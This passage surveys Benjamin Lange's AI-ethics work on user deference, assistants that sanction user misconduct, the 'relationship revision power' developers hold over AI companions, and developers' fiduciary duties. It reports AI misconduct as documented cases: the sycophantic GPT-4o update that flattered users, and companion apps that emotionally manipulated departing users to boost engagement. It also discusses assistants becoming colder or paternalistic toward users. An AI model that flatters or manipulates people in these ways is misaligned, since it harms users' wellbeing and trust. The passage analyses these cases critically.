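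Lange leaves open whether calibrated deference can last. Users tend to treat chatbots more like people after talking to them over long periods, so their deference may drift towards the kind of trust he thinks therapy should resist. After months of nightly conversations, the woman might believe the chatbot because it seems to know her, although she has no new evidence that it is reliable. If this is common, teaching patients to calibrate their deference won't be enough, and designers will have to make chatbots less likely to encourage such trust.

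### Assistants that hold users to account

In *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships* (2025), Lange, Keeling, McCroskery and the Google DeepMind researcher Arianna Manzini argue that how supportive an AI assistant is should depend on how its user behaves. They use "accountability" to mean ways of judging people's conduct and imposing sanctions when it falls short of moral standards. Friends do this when they confront someone who drinks too much or is abusive to a waiter.

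The authors see three risks in an assistant that never does so. Users may harm themselves, for instance if nobody comments on their heavy drinking. They may carry bad habits into their relationships with people, either because they come to expect no friction or because abusing the assistant has no consequences. And they may harm third parties, for example by making pornographic deepfakes.

An assistant can respond in three ways. *Distancing* means becoming less engaged, for example by adopting a more neutral tone or offering only basic help. *Disengaging* means refusing a request, such as one for advice on cheating in an exam. *Discouraging* means giving corrective feedback or prompting the user to reflect. Under a rule of proportionality, a more serious or unambiguous violation permits a stronger response. Assistants should usually start with distancing or gentle discouragement, and go further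 only if there is a pattern or a clear violation.

Suppose a man asks an assistant for help with messages to his former partner. He calls it an idiot because its draft is too polite, and it carries on in a cooler tone. He then asks for a message that will make her afraid to ignore him. The assistant replies that this would be a threat and asks what he hopes to achieve. When he asks how to find her new address so he can confront her, the assistant refuses. The insult was minor and perhaps came from a moment's frustration, but by the end his intention is clear and someone else is in danger.

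Commercial assistants already refuse many dangerous requests. The more unusual proposal is that an assistant's warmth should also depend on the user's conduct. This is risky because the authors recommend distancing for users who seem unhealthily attached to the assistant as well as for those who insult it. A lonely person may experience the cooler tone as a rejection. The authors suggest changing the tone gradually and briefly explaining why. But they also say that a friend who sees someone struggling usually offers more support, and it is odd to respond to distress with a sanction.

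The proposal can also be criticized as paternalistic. This criticism applies if an assistant comments on an adult's drinking when he only wanted a cocktail recipe, but not if it refuses to find the former partner's address, because that refusal protects her and not the man who asked. A friend who comments on someone's drinking knows him well and accepts criticism in return, while an assistant may know nothing about him beyond the last few messages. The authors concede that discouraging is more paternalistic than the other responses, but take no position on how to balance such concerns against autonomy.

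Spillover into human relationships is a harder case. Preventing it would protect other people, but only if being rude to software makes users ruder to them. The authors argue this may happen and call for empirical research on when and how assistants should respond. Without better evidence, the possibility of spillover is a weak reason to penalise an adult for swearing at an AI assistant.

The paper also leaves open who sets the norms. It proposes that assistants enforce only a minimal set, which it takes to depend on culture and context, and that ethicists, behavioural scientists, developers and affected users help work out the thresholds. Proportionality can't settle this question, because it concerns how strongly to respond to a violation, not what counts as one.

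The authors suggest that an impatient user might get a patient reply in cultures that value emotional expression, and a more neutral or corrective one in cultures that value restraint. An assistant would then have to guess its user's culture, and could easily stereotype people. In practice, developers will decide how the assistant responds, but the authors set their accountability aside as a separate subject.

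Lange's view of deference offers users some protection here. If an assistant tells them they have behaved badly, they can treat the judgment as one reason among others and reject it. But they can't overrule a refusal or a colder tone in the same way.

### Public statements

Lange also discusses AI in the news media. In a guest article in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in January 2024, he wrote that AI tools have only a limited ability to detect deepfakes, and called for resilience, education about AI and a critical attitude. On 10 February 2025, he discussed universities on the ZDF news programme *heute journal*. According to MCML's *Benjamin Lange on ZDF Heute Journal* (2025), he said that writing is an important part of thinking and that people should not fully automate it, especially in the humanities.

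Lange gave his fullest public account of AI agents in MCML's *AI Agents*, an interview from September 2025. He compared ordinary language models to oracles that people consult, and agents to a genie that takes a request, breaks it into steps and delivers the result. He considered the word "agent" misleading because it suggests a degree of autonomy, or even intentions, that these systems lack. The ethical problems he listed include unclear responsibility for mistakes, disinformation, emotional dependence among children, the elderly and lonely people, and unfair advantages for those who can afford the best agents.

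He wanted society, not technology companies alone, to set the rules, and something like the TÜV, Germany's technical inspection body, to enforce clear standards. He thought the EU's AI Act was a start but not yet tailored to agents. In his view, philosophers don't need new concepts for this, because responsibility, freedom and justice are enough if people work out how to apply them.

Lange said in the same interview that agents could free people from routine tasks but also reduce them to approving whatever sounds plausible. He calls this the question of "Who speaks first?" If someone can say only that their agent suggested something and they agreed, it is doubtful whether they took part in the decision.

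This seems to conflict with his 2024 rule that users should defer to reliable systems by default. The two are compatible if the rule covers only factual questions, such as what a scan shows, and not questions about what to do with one's life. But an agent that books a holiday or answers emails faces both kinds of question at once, because it has to work out what its user wants as well as find the facts.

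In February 2026, Lange discussed on a podcast from the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk whether chatbots can lie. He distinguished intentional deception from false statements caused by technical limitations, according to MCML's *Benjamin Lange Featured on Bayerischer Rundfunk Podcast* (2026). In the June 2026 research film *The Real Risk of AI Agents Is Manipulation Through Kindness*, he examines how trust in agents can itself become a risk, especially for vulnerable people, and warns, "As we delegate more to AI agents, we risk undermining our autonomy."

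## What AI developers owe their users: the papers of 2026

In 2025 Lange and his co-authors set aside developers' accountability. He took it up in two 2026 papers, which both start from the fact that a company can change an AI system while people are attached to it or relying on it.

### The Replika and ChatGPT updates

Replika is an app that offers an AI companion, an assistant that its makers intend people to treat as a friend, partner or confidant. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka, Replika's developer, tightened the app's age checks and removed erotic roleplay worldwide. Companions that had flirted with their users now answered "let's change the subject", and users described them as cold or as a different person. In late March Luka let people who had joined before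 February restore the old version.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, surveyed 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit. These users felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. Another 120 users rated, on a 100-point scale, how much they would mourn losing various things. They gave their Replika 64 on average, more than their car or favourite app but less than the 75 they gave a pet.

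The researchers also compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the update. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of posts. Lange correctly cites this as a roughly fivefold rise, but the numbers are small, and people who post during a controversy may differ from those who post in a normal week. De Freitas and colleagues accept that the comparison cannot establish causation, so they also ran an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. Mourning averaged 51 among those whose companion turned cold and 8 among those whose companion stayed the same. When users could restore the old companion, the average for those whose companion turned cold fell to 39. The experiment supports a causal claim, but only about how users imagined they would react.

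In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its general-purpose assistant ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Some expert testers had found the model slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI released it without an announcement and began rolling it back three days after completing the release.

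Users protested again when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts and found that some people had built their work around the old model and others were emotionally attached to it. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes a study of 30 disruptions to AI companions, which found that expressions of anxiety, grief and suicidal thoughts on Reddit rose immediately afterwards.

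### Who controls the companion

In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, Lange (2026) asks who controls an AI companion, whereas philosophers writing on the subject mostly ask whether the AI has what a friend needs. He sets out three conditions that the norms of friendship presuppose and argues that AI companions meet none of them.

*Independence* means that what each party contributes comes from within the relationship and not from an outsider's specifications. Upbringing shapes a friend's character, but the character is still her own and persists under outside pressure. An AI companion's warmth comes from the developer's choices about training, persona and memory. The companion can improvise, but only within limits the developer sets and can change.

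*Non-control* means that no outsider can decide at will how either party behaves. The developer determines how the companion responds, can change this without resistance, and can shut the companion down. Lange calls this combination "constitutive control". An employer or therapist may influence your friend, but neither has all three powers over her.

Lange now argues that a nanny is not a counterexample, because parents control her role but not her temperament. Earp and a large group of co-authors, including Lange, had used the nanny in 2025 as an example of a "layered" relationship. Parents set her duties and can dismiss her. If they dislike how she treats the child, they can ask her to be gentler or hire someone else, but they can't directly change her temperament.

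*Non-substitutability* means no outsider can replace one party while the relationship formally continues. When your doctor retires, you start a new relationship with her successor. But when a developer replaces the model behind an AI companion, the name and chat history stay the same, and the user carries on with what may be a different system.

Lange calls the resulting power Unilateral Relationship Revision Power (URRP). A developer has this power when it can rewrite how a companion treats its user and the user cannot hold the developer to account within the interaction. He compares this to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano supplies the words Christian uses to woo Roxane. Even if Roxane knew, she could not hold Christian answerable for words that weren't his, and talking to Christian would not reach Cyrano. A user who complains to her companion about an update is in the same position.

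### Why the design is wrong

Lange does not think that this power is wrong in itself, since novelists have it over characters whom readers love. He objects to combining it with a product that cultivates the norms of personal relationships. His argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who deliberately leads people to rely on certain expectations acquires obligations regarding those expectations.
2. Developers of AI companions do this through persistent memory, warm personas and gradually increasing intimacy.
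3. Users come to expect what they would expect of a friend, namely that the other party is committed to them, is safe to confide in and will answer for how it treats them.
4. Because the developer has URRP, the interaction cannot meet these expectations.
5. It is a distinct wrong to create an environment that systematically encourages expectations it cannot meet.

He concludes that designing such companions is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning there is a weighty moral reason against it that other reasons may outweigh. This holds even without malice or a harmful update.

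Lange supports the first premise with the example of a financial adviser who wins a client's trust over many months and can't then say that she never promised anything. For the last premise, he imagines that her firm scripted the whole friendly service and remains free to reassign her. Even if the firm gives notice and compensates its clients, he finds it objectionable that the firm encouraged an attachment it was never in a position to honour.

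Lange argues that a developer cannot cancel its obligations by explaining in its terms of service what the product is. The adviser could not cancel hers by putting a disclaimer in the contract, because her conduct created them. He also argues that the obligations remain even if users know they are talking to an AI. In his view, users' expectations come from months of attentive, personal conversation, and developers design companions so that this knowledge does not govern how people engage with them.

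This reply explains why informed users still become attached, but attachment alone isn't enough to support the argument. People grieve for pets without expecting them to answer for their conduct, and the Replika users expected to mourn a pet even more than their AI companion. Better evidence for the third premise is that many users called the 2023 update a betrayal, which implies a broken obligation. But some may have meant that Luka had betrayed them, and a company can answer for that in public.

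### Three consequences and three remedies

Suppose a man tells his AI companion about his divorce, and it asks how he is every evening until an update makes it curt. Lange calls the first problem *normative hollowing*: the companion expressed concern, but nobody in the conversation was ever committed to him. The man has also confided in something whose conduct is controlled by a company outside the conversation, which Lange calls *displaced vulnerability*. Finally, nobody in the conversation can apologise for the change. Lange calls this *structural irreconcilability* and argues that even reversing the update would be just another product decision.

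Lange claims that these problems arise from who holds power over the AI, whatever the AI is like. That is doubtful for normative hollowing. He says that a companion that users run and control on their own computers would not involve URRP. But its kind words would not commit anyone either, so the hollowing seems to depend at least partly on what the AI lacks.

Lange proposes three design principles. Under *commitment calibration*, a companion should not say "I'll always be here for you" unless the company will stand behind what that conveys. The second principle is that developers should separate their commercial interests from their power to revise companions, for example through independent review of updates and limits on making money from intimate disclosures. *Continuity assurance* means advance notice, a period in which users can opt out, and a chat history they can take elsewhere. The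 experiment by De Freitas and colleagues offers some support for letting users opt out, although people who could restore their old companion still mourned more than those whose companion had not changed. Lange accepts that his principles only partly replace the answerability of a friend.

A weaker form of the argument applies to general-purpose assistants. Lange thinks a company takes on some of the same obligations if it can foresee that people will use its assistant as a companion and does nothing about it.

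### How a developer becomes a fiduciary

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) asks what developers owe anyone who uses an assistant over a long period. The paper won the Best Paper Award for Law and Policy at AIES 2026, a conference on AI, ethics and society, as MCML announced in October.

A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, holds discretionary power over another person's important interests and has undertaken to act for that person. Employers have such power over their employees but are not their fiduciaries, so Lange relies on the undertaking, which may be implicit. An assistant built for advice or support seems attentive and concerned for the user, which invites people to rely on the company that maintains it. In his view, the company has thereby undertaken to act for them, regardless of the contract's terms.

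The undertaking is stronger the more sensitive the assistant's purpose, the more users disclose to it, and the longer the company intends them to keep using it. Once it is strong enough, all four fiduciary duties apply, though they demand more of the developer of a companion than of the developer of a productivity tool. Lange thinks they apply even to the developer of an ordinary assistant if someone has used it for months with custom instructions. Including ordinary assistants is the most disputable step, because a friendly manner is not always a promise to put someone first, just as diners expect even an attentive waiter to recommend expensive wine.

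| Duty | What the developer must do | Risk to the user | One measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loyalty | Not put its own interests before the user's | Answers that keep the user engaged at the user's expense | Separate the teams responsible for engagement from those that shape the assistant's behaviour |
| Care | Acquire the knowledge that competent decisions require | Harm that builds up too slowly for the user to notice | Monitor for patterns across many users |
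| Candour | Disclose what users need to know to protect themselves | A relationship that the assistant misrepresents or the developer changes without notice | Announce material changes in advance |
| Good faith | Use its authority for purposes that fit the relationship | Revisions on grounds the user never authorised | Review and record the grounds for major revisions |

A developer's duty of care includes checking whether its system harms users. If it could detect that long conversations are feeding some users' delusions and does not check, it breaches this duty even if nobody could have prevented the harm. It may choose a system that hides conversations from it to protect privacy, but not to avoid finding out about harm. Lange concedes that closer monitoring also gives the developer more power over its users.

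Candour applies to the assistant's behaviour as well as to the company's announcements. Warning users at sign-up that an assistant tends to flatter people does little good, because they forget the warning or assume that their current conversation is an exception. Lange concludes that the assistant itself must stop flattering them.

### Conflicts of interest

A trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture she personally profits from breaches her duty even if the venture succeeds, because beneficiaries are entitled to judgement free of competing interests. Lange applies the same rule to developers, so a company that lets its interest in engagement shape an assistant breaches its duty of loyalty whether or not anyone suffers.

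Only some measures of success create a conflict. Loyalty requires signals that track real benefit to users. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect substitute, and relying on them is at first a failure of care. It becomes a failure of loyalty if the company knows the ratings are misleading and does nothing because a correction would reduce engagement. Measures of retention or revenue create the conflict directly.

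By this test the ChatGPT update looks mainly like a failure of care. OpenAI relied on ratings and had no test for sycophancy before release, although its staff had discussed the risk. It did withdraw the update within days of seeing the problem. Failing to announce the update was also a breach of candour. Some companion apps are a clearer example of disloyalty. De Freitas and co-authors found that many of them answered a user's goodbye with emotional manipulation, according to Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025). In some cases this increased engagement after the goodbye as much as 14-fold.

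Under fiduciary law, a fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if possible. If she can't, she must neutralise it so that it doesn't affect her judgement, and if she can't do that either, she must stop the conflicted activity. Separate teams, independent reviews and audit trails are ways to neutralise a conflict. Lange doubts that they will be enough, because a financial adviser's commission is distinct from her advice, while engagement may be part of what a company trains its assistant to achieve. A company could stop training on retention data, but as long as its income depends on people coming back, it will have a reason to prefer whichever model brings them back.

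### Changing an assistant for the user's own good

Lange tests the duty of good faith on a developer who decides that users would be better off with an assistant that pushes back more often. The developer expects the change to reduce engagement but makes it anyway, after announcing it and giving its reasons. People who had set up the assistant to work in a particular way then find that it resists them, and in some cases the update has overridden their settings.

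The company has not been disloyal, since it is acting against its commercial interest. It has not ignored or mishandled any pattern of harm, and it has been open about what it is doing. Lange thinks that users can still object to the reasons for the change, because they signed up for an assistant, not for the company's idea of how they should live. He compares the company to a trustee who invests competently and profitably but lets her own ideology guide her choices. The objection holds even if the company is right about what is good for its users.

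The case is less clear if the old assistant was sycophantic. Lange holds that flattery breaches candour, so the developer would have to correct it, largely by making the assistant push back more. The developer then has to judge how agreeable an assistant ought to be, and that judgement determines whether an update repairs a fault or imposes an ideal. Lange suggests submitting such judgements to independent review. He says that developers have no authority to impose new designs on existing users, but in practice he asks only that they justify such changes more fully and offer alternatives where possible.

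Good faith leaves developers largely free in the initial design, because users accept the assistant as they find it. It also permits later changes to comply with the law, prevent abuse or protect minors and third parties, if that is the real reason for them. Luka could cite the Italian order, but the order covered only Italians' data and cannot by itself justify removing a feature for adults everywhere. Even if the removal was justified, Luka breached candour by making it without warning.

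These rules restrict the 2025 proposal that assistants should respond to users' misconduct. A developer may add a refusal to help a man track down his former partner, because that prevents abuse. An assistant that starts commenting on its user's drinking is much closer to the case Lange condemns, unless monitoring has revealed a pattern of harm that the duty of care requires the developer to address. Lange has not contradicted himself, since he and his colleagues took no position on how to weigh autonomy against paternalism. But popular assistants already have many established users, so developers could often introduce the more paternalistic responses only as an option or in a new product. URRP adds another difficulty, because an assistant that turns cold holds a rude user to account when the user has no way within the conversation to hold the company to account for its rules.

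### Whether the law should treat developers as fiduciaries

The idea has a controversial precedent. Balkin (2015), a legal scholar, argued that online companies which collect personal data should be "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those doctors and lawyers owe patients and clients. Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubt that such duties would solve the problems of market dominance and surveillance-based business models. They fear that the label would make people complacent about the platforms' power and lead them to give up on stronger regulation. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) notes that critics also consider the model incompatible with Delaware corporate law and companies' own interests.

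Lange replies that his claim is narrower. It covers only assistants that people rely on over time, it concerns how developers organise themselves internally, and he offers it as a complement to regulation and competition policy. This answers the worry about abandoning regulation, at least in intention, but does much less to address the conflict with shareholders, which looks worse in light of his own analysis of engagement. The scope is also not very narrow if it includes everyone who has used a general-purpose assistant for months. Lange himself warns that developers might adopt a few of his measures, claim to comply and leave the conflict unresolved.

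He also admits that the account draws on common-law and civil-law traditions and may need adjusting for other cultures. He leaves open what developers owe to people whose employer or institution makes them use an assistant, who is responsible for models that users run themselves, and how the duties relate to the EU's AI Act.

Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) take a legal approach instead. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief published in August, they propose that Congress impose a duty of loyalty on companies whose AI agents act on a user's behalf, beginning with sectors such as healthcare and finance. These companies would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence an agent and avoid steering users towards their own products against the users' interests. They could use the data they collect only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent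 to other uses, and they would need the user's approval before some high-stakes actions.

Lange agrees with the brief by Genasci Smith and colleagues that disclosure is not enough and that disloyalty can be wrong without causing harm. They disagree about where the duty comes from. Lange derives it from what a developer leads its users to rely on, whereas Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts are unlikely to impose it without new legislation. Marks (2026) is closer to Lange, arguing in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that courts can already identify fiduciary relationships from the facts of each case.

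The two proposals also protect different people. The Stanford duty would cover an agent that books a single hotel room but not a companion that only talks, while Lange's duties cover the companion but probably not the single booking. The brief answers the objection about shareholders better, since doctors and financial firms already owe duties to patients and clients that sometimes override those to shareholders. Genasci Smith and colleagues also take enforcement more seriously. A traveller whose agent books an overpriced partner hotel may never find out, and would lose too little to sue, so they want companies to report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Lange's measures depend largely on developers restraining themselves voluntarily.
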